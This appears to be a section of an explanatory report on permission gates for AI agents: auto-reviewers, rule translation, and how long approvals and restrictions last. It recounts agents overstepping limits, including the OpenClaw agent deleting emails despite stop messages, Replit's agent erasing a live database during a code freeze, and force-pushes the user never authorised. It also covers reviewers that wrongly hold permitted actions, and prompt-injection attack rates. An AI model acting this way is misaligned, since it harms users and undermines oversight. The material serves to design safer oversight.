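NOMOS's choice makes sense for a company policy, since a rule that nothing can satisfy would stop all work, but it is wrong for a condition that a person attaches to an approval. The person agreed only on that condition, so a system that can't check it doesn't have the person's approval.

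The in-car assistant's checks are also weaker than a gate in a more basic way, because the assistant can act without passing them. If a check crashes, the assistant continues as if that check had found nothing. Revisions are also limited, and in the published algorithm, if the code still finds violations at the end, the model revises its plan once more and the assistant carries it out without another check. The assistant succeeded on all three attempts at 16 of 30 test tasks, while the organisers' baseline did so on 15. The assistant used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline.

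Models also introduce their own errors in meaning, often small ones. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a request to let developers read project files. A model might grant access to `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`, and so expose any other folder whose name begins with "project-". In NOMOS, a compiled rule was too strict instead. The airline policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows a customer to upgrade the cabin on the same flights. Both changes go through one tool, and the rule blocked both.

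Models seem to lose less of a written condition when they translate it in small steps with a fixed form. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that translated 372 requirements directly into code got fewer than one in six fully right, mostly because it produced no rule at all for valid requirements. Habib and colleagues used a different test and measure, and found that a model using their template translated 95.7% of sentences faithfully. The same model translated 89.5% faithfully when it wrote rules directly, without the template.

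### Checking a translation

A rule can compile and still be wrong. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) translated 389 access rules into the policy language Rego, and 371 compiled. The system also generated tests for each rule: 82.2% of the rules passed the tests for access they should allow, and 98.9% passed those for access they should deny. But the system based each rule and its tests on the same reading of the original sentence. If the model had missed a condition such as "after tonight's backup", the tests would have omitted it too, and the rule would have passed. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy therefore plan to generate the rules and tests separately.

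Palumbo and colleagues propose two checks on meaning. A translation passes the *coverage* check if every requirement in the text has at least one rule, and the *faithfulness* check if the text supports every rule. It can pass either one and fail the other. A single rule that requires `target` to be `staging` is faithful to the reply about the migration, but it doesn't cover the backup.

*Back-translation* mainly tests faithfulness. In Habib and colleagues' version, code uses a template to turn each rule back into an English sentence, a model compares that sentence with the original, and a person reviews any mismatch. This check, together with a few simple tests in code, flagged 75 of the 714 sentences (10.5%) and caught 26 of the 31 that contained real errors. Of the other flagged sentences, 24 had minor problems and 25 were fine.

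Three of the five errors that got through were rules that had lost a condition, although only four of the 31 errors were of that kind. A rule without its condition still sounds like the original sentence, so it's easy to accept. This is the error that would turn "staging, after tonight's backup" into "staging". Adding a second model from a different family reduced the missed errors only from five to four.

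Models are also unreliable when they review many rules together. *Hybrid AI Patterns* planted faults in sets of rules. Ordinary code found every structural fault, but when a set of 64 rules contained one that could never apply, model reviewers found it in only two or three sets out of ten. It is best to use code for structural checks and models only for comparing meanings.

The remaining safeguard is the person who wrote the condition. They can compare the read-back with what they meant, which no checking program can do, but they still have to notice any errors. Habib and colleagues send flagged rules to a human reviewer but didn't test how well reviewers do.

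Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, did test people, but on a harder task. They showed 62 participants formal-logic rules for an agent playing capture the flag and asked whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it finish its task. The participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate when the rules were valid and less accurate when they weren't. They were about equally confident when right and when wrong, and those with training in formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

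People should find it much easier to judge a plain-English read-back of their own request, so the 45% doesn't apply here, though the tendency to approve might. Someone who has just typed a condition expects to see it repeated, so a read-back that mentions staging but not the backup could look right at a glance.

The design of the read-back can make an omission easier to see. In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), a model links each part of a formal rule to the phrase it came from. An interface could use such links to highlight every phrase in the reply that has a matching part in the rule. If the model had dropped "after tonight's backup", that phrase would stay unmarked. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses drawing rules as timelines for people who can't read the logic, which would suit conditions about time.

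Code can also run the rule on a few cases and show the results:

| Migration | Result |
|---|---|
| Production, at any time | Blocked |
| Staging, now | Blocked |
| Staging, after `orders-nightly` succeeds | Allowed once |

If the model had dropped the backup condition, the second row would show "Allowed", which is easier to notice than a missing phrase. The table does not show whether `orders-nightly` backs up the right database, so the person has to know that or look it up before confirming.

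## Letting a second model decide what the person has permitted

Policy compilation requires the person to confirm each new rule, which takes time and attention. Some agent products skip this confirmation. When the agent proposes an action that would normally need approval, the harness sends the action and the person's messages to a second model, an *auto-reviewer*, which returns "allow" or "block". Code then enforces that decision.

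The agent can't override a "block", just as it can't override a person's denial. But the reviewer, like the agent, decides by interpreting free text. If it misreads the person's typed "no" as a "yes", the gate runs the action.

### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness treats proposed actions in three ways:

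1. It runs actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions that the user has allowed in advance.
2. It runs file edits inside the project folder, because users can inspect and undo these with version control.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.

When auto mode starts, the harness suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command. These rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

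The review has two stages. In the first, the model is told to err towards blocking and answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. If it flags the action, it receives the same input again and is told to reason carefully before answering. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs. If the reviewer's answer is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action. Anthropic first used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer and now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

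The reviewer's instructions list the kinds of action to block, which now include production migrations. They also explain how to interpret what the user wants. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

### What the reviewer receives

Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the tools' outputs. An agent that has reasoned its way to a bad action might otherwise persuade the reviewer with the same argument. In the March case, the agent decided that "no" meant "just do it, stop asking", and this kind of reviewer would not have seen that interpretation. Removing tool outputs also keeps the reviewer from reading instructions that attackers may have hidden in them.

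When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's prose and the tool outputs, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A reviewer therefore has to read free text, since only the person's words distinguish a requested deletion from an unrequested one.

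The reviewer's restricted input can leave out evidence needed to judge an action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

The same restriction affects the reply "Yes, but only on staging, and after tonight's backup." According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer treats a limit stated in conversation as a reason to block, so it should block any production migration, and a staging migration before the backup. When the backup finishes, the reviewer doesn't receive the output that shows this. The agent's own judgement that a condition has been met doesn't lift the limit either, so under these rules the staging migration would stay blocked until the person wrote again. A developer could avoid this with a hook that attaches a note to a tool's result, because the reviewer does receive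 such notes.

Approvals in conversation have to be specific. "You can force-push" doesn't approve any force push, because a force push overwrites the history of a shared branch and the user hasn't named the branch. An approval normally covers one action. The reviewer is a model that receives these rules as instructions, so it may not always apply them. It also rereads the conversation for each check, so it can miss a limit the user set earlier if the harness has since shortened the context.

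Auto mode would do little to protect a typed "no" to a plan. If the March exchange had taken place in that mode, the model's edits to the project files would have run without review, because they fall in the second group above.

### Error rates in both directions

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 52 real *overeager* actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. An employee had denied each of these overeager actions, or someone had flagged it afterwards.

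| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the unnecessary blocks, but it more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through, to 17%. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

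In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent force-pushed. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic says the reviewer finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether it covers everything the action would do. Changes to the prompt haven't fixed this without unacceptable drawbacks.

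Agents make the same mistake when they misjudge which action a reply is about, and hiding the agent's arguments from the reviewer doesn't make the person's reply any clearer.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the denial gives only the name of the rule that the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". This gives the agent less information than the structured reasons that seemed to help agents finish their tasks in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

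After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the person gets approval requests again. Approving the next request turns auto mode back on. In runs with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. An unnecessary block therefore usually results in one retry, so Anthropic can tolerate some of them.

### Codex's auto-review

Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can edit project files but can't reach the network by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that handles only requests to act outside the sandbox, which would otherwise go to the person. If the reviewer wrongly approves a request, the sandbox still restricts the agent's other actions.

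This reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's does. Its input usually includes the agent's visible messages and the tools' outputs, and it can make its own read-only checks. It could therefore learn from a log that tonight's backup had finished, but it could also read a misleading message from the agent or text planted by an attacker.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

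In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions. The 90.3% can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's 83% (100% minus the 17% missed), because OpenAI wrote its cases and Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved.

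Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a comparison of auto mode with Codex's auto-review, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. Testers ran 720 attacks with planted instructions against each agent. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review. But with no reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap comes from the agents. Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by about two-thirds.

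Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can select a denied action and approve it for one retry. The reviewer then reviews the retry with the user's approval as context, and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The reviewer then makes the binding decision and the person's "yes" is only advisory, which reverses their usual roles. This is safe because the action stays blocked, but someone who has just clicked to approve an exact command could reasonably expect it to run. Claude Code also blocks some actions even when the user types an approval. To run one of these, the user has to leave auto mode and answer an ordinary approval request, or run the command themselves.

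### Showing the reviewer what a command did

Both products' reviewers can misjudge a command whose text doesn't reveal its effects, such as `npm run db:push`. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, an October study, built a system called Caper that runs the command first and reviews it afterwards:

1. Save a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works.
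2. Run the command there with the network switched off, recording the files it reads or changes and the connections it attempts.
3. Condense the record into a short report, typically about 1 KB.
4. Give the reviewer the task, the conversation, the command and the report.
5. If the reviewer allows the command, keep the changes and pass the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, restore the snapshot and give the agent the reason.

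They compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way to do the job causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks the agent to run also damages an unrelated file. Each of these tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden damage | Safe twins blocked |
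|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, then a model) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (safety model) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (safety model) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (safety model) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS (agent sees and can undo changes) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
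| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the auto mode row doesn't measure Anthropic's product as customers use it. The comparison with Caper inside Claude Code is still fair because both used the same two models.

A stricter reviewer wouldn't have closed the gap. Without the report, Caper's own reviewer still allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer blocked the same share of safe twins. That share fell to 1.0% only when the reviewer had the observed effects.

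One of the tasks resembles the migration example. The user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which also dropped three database tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

That database was a local file, which Caper could restore. If the command used a live database on another server, a trial run with the network off would record only a failed connection, and a run with the network on would change the live data before the reviewer had decided.

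Caper also does little about misread consent. On the hidden-damage tasks, the reviewer did best when it had only the command and the report, with 1.0% harm and no twins blocked. It didn't need the user's words because nobody had asked the agent to wipe a source file. But even a perfect report of the effects wouldn't settle whether "clean up the PR" covers a force push.

### Reviewers that block too much

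*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found the opposite problem from Anthropic's. The researchers described 106 workplace decisions to language models, using 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and asked whether an agent should proceed or hold. Asking a person counted as holding. The models wrongly held 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those that should have been held.

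Many scenarios resemble a well-known scandal or accident. In one, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices using a method that a legal review has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations correctly held the notices. In the legitimate version, the agent has a single notice to send, and separate checks have confirmed its legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process, but 24 of the 30 still held it. In another scenario, none of the 30 let an agent raise a customer's credit limit, even though the fairness checks were complete and signed.

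The size of this effect is uncertain. The rate of wrongful holds falls to 19.4% when 17 scenarios in which the test software had added an unintended risk flag are excluded, and rises to 41.1% when the majority labels of three outside raters are used. Wrongful allows stay below 1.3% in both cases. Serdar and Mertayak acknowledge that the actions labelled "proceed" may simply have been harder to judge.

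The prompt may also explain part of the result. Every model received the same one, which listed "external", "sensitive" and "costly" among the reasons to ask a person. A debt notice is arguably all of these, so a model that held it for approval may have been following the prompt. Nobody has tested other wordings on these scenarios.

Anthropic's figures seem to contradict these, with 0.4% of harmless actions blocked and 17% of overeager ones missed. But Anthropic measured unnecessary blocks on ordinary programming work, where most actions raise no concern, and uses its second stage specifically to remove them. SteerBench-Work consists largely of actions that look dangerous even when authorised. The kind of uncertainty also matters. Serdar and Mertayak describe AmPermBench, an outside test of auto mode with vaguely scoped requests, which mainly found that auto mode let through too many unsafe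 actions. Models may be too cautious about alarming actions with documented permission and too trusting when a vague request could cover the action.

A larger model isn't always a better reviewer. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 wrongly held 26.8% of permitted actions, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini wrongly held only 12.5%. However, mini also wrongly allowed three of 50 actions, compared with one for the larger model. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether safety models change their verdict when only the authorisation changes, found a large difference in favour of the larger model. On one set of 24 pairs of cases, Qwen3.5-9B got both cases right in four pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. A company therefore has to test the particular model it adopts on the kinds of request the company handles.

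### Predicting what a particular person would allow

A reviewer could also work from a general statement of the person's preferences. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (November 2025), using phone permissions such as whether an app may use the camera. They asked 307 people to describe their attitude to privacy in their own words and collected 14,682 permission decisions from them.

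GPT-4o made the same choice as the individual 66.5% of the time without the descriptions and 70.4% of the time with them. A Mistral model improved from 67.4% to 69.9%. The effect varied widely between people, with personalisation raising agreement by up to 55 percentage points for some and lowering it by up to 33 for others.

The person's first choice isn't always the better one. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants 611 decisions in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them about whether to allow access, along with the model's reasons. Participants accepted the model's decision in 48.6% of these cases. They accepted it in 59.8% of cases where the model was stricter than they were, and in 27.3% of cases where they had refused access and the model was more permissive. Some may have accepted the model's decision because its explanation sounded convincing.

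Newer models might do better than these older ones, but part of the error comes from the descriptions. People leave things out, and they don't always act on the preferences they state. A reviewer can infer something about the writer from "I'm careful with production," but not whether tonight's migration may run. Using such statements to make a reviewer stricter seems reasonable, but letting them replace a "yes" to a specific action seems much riskier.

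### The reviewer compared with the person it replaces

The strongest evidence for auto-reviewers comes from comparing them with real approvers, who accept nearly every request. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on programming tasks without telling them what the study measured. Once per session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and the reverse happened in only six.

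The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", so this tested attention more than the interpretation of consent. The reviewer misjudges what the person meant by "clean up the PR", which the person would know on reading the request.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

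For routine commands that a person would approve without reading, an auto-reviewer is probably safer than asking the person, and it avoids an interruption. The safety advantage disappears when the person reads carefully and the action is serious. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

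### When users don't know who is deciding

People can make that choice only if they know a model is answering for them. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex. They set up each agent with a new account, gave it access to a test mailbox or folder if it had settings for that, and tried the same tasks under each permission setting.

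The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log recorded the call with `approvalRequired: false`. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. Users could not turn this off without giving up either the approval setting or the tool.

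The log is good evidence that the product skipped the approval request. Claude's explanation is weaker evidence, because a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong. Michael and Roesner concluded that an auto-reviewer had made the decision, but they couldn't inspect the software, and a fixed rule that treats drafts as harmless would have looked the same from outside. A draft does little damage, since someone still has to send it. The label was misleading whether an auto-reviewer or a fixed rule made the decision.

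They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They don't report a fix, and it's unclear whether the setting still works this way.

Among the other agents, Codex had a visible switch for auto-review, which was off by default but applied to every tool in the session once it was on. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

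Since then, Anthropic has openly made review by a model the norm. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and later versions extended it to every plan. The first terminal session that starts in auto mode by default shows a notice. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. "Automatically approve" is also the default in the Cowork side panel of Anthropic's browser extension.

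Some buttons that answer the current request also hand over later decisions. When a task in a shared channel first needs one of the user's connected services, the user can choose "Allow", which according to Anthropic starts the work in auto mode. In Claude Code, users can approve a plan by choosing "Yes, and use auto mode". A user focused on the plan could easily miss the second half of that label.

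A user who wants to keep making a particular decision in Claude Code can write an ask rule for it, because explicit ask rules still produce an approval request in auto mode. With such a rule for `run_migration`, the harness would request the person's approval for each migration, regardless of how the reviewer interpreted the conversation.

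## How long a permission or a restriction lasts

An ask rule for `run_migration` will still produce an approval request next month because the harness reads it from a settings file. If the person instead types "ask me before every migration", the instruction works only while the model still receives it and gives it enough weight.

| Where the decision sits | How long it lasts | Does code enforce it? |
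|---|---|---|
| A message in the conversation | Until the session ends or the harness drops the message | No |
| An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md | Until someone edits the file | No |
| An approval of file edits for one Claude Code session | Until the session ends | Yes |
| A saved permission rule | Until someone removes it | Yes |
| The access rights of a credential | Until someone changes them | Yes |

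A decision can last without being binding, as the second row shows. Two well-known incidents are examples of the first two rows. In the first, the restriction apparently disappeared from the conversation, and in the second, the agent broke a restriction that was still in a file.

### How a harness shortens a conversation

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long session eventually fills that space with files, command output and earlier messages. Many harnesses then use *context summarisation*, which developers also call compaction:

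1. The harness detects that the prompt is close to the limit.
2. A model writes a shorter account of the older messages.
3. The harness replaces those messages with the account, and the session continues.

An agent can't obey a restriction that the account leaves out, however well it follows instructions. The person may not notice the omission, because the original message can still be visible on their screen.

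Conditions about time are especially easy to lose in a summary. Suppose the person answers the migration request at 4 p.m. with "Yes, but only on staging, and after tonight's backup", and the agent works on other things until the backup finishes at 2 a.m. A summary written at 9 p.m. might read "The user approved the staging migration." Anyone checking this quickly would probably accept it, because the user did approve the migration, but it omits the backup condition, so the agent could now migrate before the backup.

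A long session may be summarized several times. If each summary kept a given restriction with probability *q*, independently of the others, the restriction would survive *k* summaries with probability *q*ᵏ. If *q* were 95%, an illustrative figure, it would survive ten summaries about 60% of the time.

Omitting a "no" from a summary is much more serious than omitting a "yes", because the agent may go on to do what the person refused. If a "yes" is missing, the agent asks again or a gate blocks the call, and the person has to repeat themselves.

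### The OpenClaw agent and the inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

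Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to move emails to the trash. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

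The number of emails deleted is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, in a summary marked as AI-generated. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue wrote that she had watched the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox.

Yue wasn't sure of the cause either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed something. If one of those instructions remained and her restriction was lost, the agent would have had reason to act without waiting.

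Compaction may explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued, since the stop messages were too recent to have been compacted away. The harness may have held the messages back until the agent finished its current work. The model may have received them and given them too little weight. Or a command may already have been running in a loop, which would have continued even if the model had interpreted them correctly. The screenshot is consistent with all three explanations.

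A rule requiring approval for any command that trashes email would have stopped the first deletion, regardless of what the summary contained. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been stricter, and it would have suited the task, because an agent can suggest deletions without being able to delete emails.

A separate stop control would have limited the damage but not prevented it, since Yue first had to notice what was happening. The control would have to be code that ends the running command and refuses new tool calls, and it would have to work from wherever the person is. Yue could send messages from her phone, but she could stop the agent only from her desk.

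The successful trial used a small inbox, which never filled the context, so it didn't test whether an instruction survives compaction. A test of a typed restriction should run long enough for the harness to summarise the session.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had repeatedly declared a code freeze in his conversation with Replit's agent before it erased his live database in July 2025. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a directive in the file `replit.md` also banned changes without his explicit permission and required the agent to show him every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capitals, though a quotation in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) suggests that those warnings were about the agent's habit of inventing data.

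The agent ran its destructive command after some database queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted breaking instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also referred to the directive in `replit.md`, so the text was probably still available to it when it ran the command, although it may have reread the file only when asked. If the text was still available, the restriction had lasted, but only as advice.

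Repeating the instruction didn't help. According to The Register, Lemkin wrote on 20 July that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

A stored rule that denied `npm run db:push` would have blocked the command that did the damage, but the agent might have run the same script in another way. Replit chose to restrict access to the live database, which protects it however the script is run. At the time, Replit's apps used one database for both testing and live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the two, along with better recovery and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without changing anything.

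SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. That seems right, because the protection ends when the user leaves the mode to do other work, and a freeze has to hold for the live system while development continues elsewhere.

Replit now states that its agent can't modify the production database. But when a user publishes an app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the production database that the agent made to the development database, including deleting columns and tables. Publishing has therefore become the binding decision, and a user who publishes to release a new button could also delete a column of customer data.

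A stop control would have done little here, because Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss only afterwards.

### Limits typed in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode gives typed limits more force than Lemkin's or Yue's had. Its reviewer blocks actions that break a limit such as "don't push", even if the default rules allow them. But auto mode doesn't store the limit as a rule, so it can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it.

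Once the message is gone, the default applies, so the harm depends on the default. The reviewer normally lets the agent push to most branches of the repository it is working in, so losing "don't push until I review" would let a push through. Production migrations are on the list of actions to block, so they would stay blocked even if the user's ban on them disappeared. Staging migrations aren't on that list, so in the running example, losing the condition "after tonight's backup" would do the most harm.

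Some actions never reach the reviewer because Claude Code applies saved allow rules first, with a few exceptions. Suppose a user chose "don't ask again" for `git push` in the spring and today types "don't push until I review". Under the documented order, the old rule allows the push before the reviewer can apply the new instruction, so only the agent's own compliance would prevent it. A setting that sends every shell command to the reviewer should fix this.

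Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* advises users to pick a mechanism according to how firm the limit has to be:

| What the user wants | Mechanism | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| To decide each time | An ask rule for the command | The user always gets an approval request, and the reviewer can't answer it |
| To rule the action out | A deny rule | Claude Code blocks the action before the reviewer sees it, and nothing the user types overrides this |
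| A limit for this session | A typed message | The reviewer blocks matching actions, unless compaction removes the message |

For a "durable guarantee", Anthropic recommends an ask or deny rule.

Users can also store written instructions for the reviewer in a settings file. One kind, called `hard_deny`, blocks matching actions whatever the user says in the conversation. Compaction shouldn't remove these instructions, because they are stored outside the conversation, but a model still has to decide whether each action matches them. Anthropic therefore directs users to ordinary deny rules for actions that must never run.

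Deny rules match the text of a command, so a rule against `git push` doesn't stop `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. The reviewer judges what a command does, so it might well apply a typed limit to the second form too. But the deny rule still applies if a summary drops the typed limit, so using both is safer when leaving an agent to work overnight.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

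Stored permissions have the opposite problem of staying in force after the reason for them has gone. A *standing permission* saves the person from answering the same request again, and the person usually grants it with one click during a particular task. Claude Code's request to run `npm test`, for example, offers a plain yes, a plain no and two broader approvals. One saves a rule that covers `npm test` with any options, and the other turns on auto mode.

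Both broader approvals let more actions run later without asking the person. None of the four answers reverses this, since "No" blocks only the current call and leaves every earlier permission in place. Over time, a user's answers can therefore only add permissions. Wang and colleagues criticize "always allow" buttons and session-wide grants in general for this reason, and find no principled way to narrow the boundaries again.

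They use the Replit deletion as an example of what such growth can lead to. The agent's access was certainly too broad, but accounts from the time don't suggest that it had grown. Replit's shared database gave the agent that access from the start, so the incident is better evidence for narrow default permissions than for the danger of accumulated approvals.

When a person chooses "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves a rule in a file at the root of the repository, and Anthropic says the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. Approving a chain of commands can save up to five rules at once. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the request can display everything the new rule would allow, which limits surprises.

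But the display can only describe the situation at the time it is shown. If a developer saves a rule for `npm run db:push` while the project uses a scratch database, the rule still matches after a colleague points the project at the live database. Auto mode suspends rules like this, but Claude Code restores them when the user leaves the mode.

Software can also offer choices that narrow permissions. In auto mode, the first time the agent tries to use its file tools to read outside its working folders, the user can refuse and block such reads from then on. After saving a new configuration, one of Anthropic's setup commands offers to remove allow rules that auto-approve destructive commands. An ordinary approval request could also offer a fifth answer, "No, and never for production".

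### Taking a permission back

Research on agent permissions has focused on how users grant them. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 research systems they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them. Two of the six, IsolateGPT and MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions, so a user who notices a mistake during a long job has to end the session to correct it. Two other systems learn from the user's decisions but don't let the user prevent or undo this learning.

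Some of the other systems may be research prototypes that lack a settings screen because the experiments didn't need one. Even so, it matters whether users can withdraw a permission, and a study that tests only how they grant it will miss problems that appear months later.

The commercial agents generally did better, but Michael and Roesner found an important exception in their mid-2026 tests. Claude Cowork users had no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it if the user reopened them. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only lasting remedies were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

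Cowork's request for permission to delete files carried a warning suggesting that starting a new task would remove the old task's permission. Michael and Roesner report that it did not. A user could reasonably have believed that the access had ended.

Their method would make a good routine test for any agent product. They revoked a permission, asked the agent to repeat the task, and checked whether the attempt failed and whether the menus showed the change. A product can pass one of these checks and fail the other, for example by removing a permission from the menu while an open session continues to use it.

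### What a stored decision needs

If a gate checks a stored permission *p* when the agent makes a call *c* at time *t*, it should let the call run only if

*p* covers *c*, and *t* < expiry(*p*), and *p* is still on the list at time *t*, and no restriction covers *c*.

The expiry removes permissions that are no longer needed but that nobody remembered to revoke. The 15-minute limit in UT Austin's design suits an approval of one exact action, but would make a standing permission pointless. A standing permission could instead end with the task, or after a month without use. The second option would keep `npm test` approved for someone who runs it daily and remove the database command allowed once in the spring. Any expiry leads to some repeat approval requests, so it makes sense to let permissions for harmless commands last longer.

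Restrictions, unlike permissions, should not expire automatically. If a permission lapses too early, the person gets an extra question, but if a code freeze lapses too early, the agent can change the live system. When a freeze reaches its end date, the system should therefore prompt someone to lift it and keep it in force until they do.

People also need a list of the permissions and restrictions in force. Claude Code's `/permissions` command shows every rule and the file it comes from. It would also help to show when each rule was added and last used, because a user can't tell from a line such as `npm run db:push` that it dates from a test that ended months ago. The list is just as useful for restrictions. If Yue had been able to check one before pointing the agent at her real inbox, she would have seen no rule about deletion and known that her instruction was only a message.

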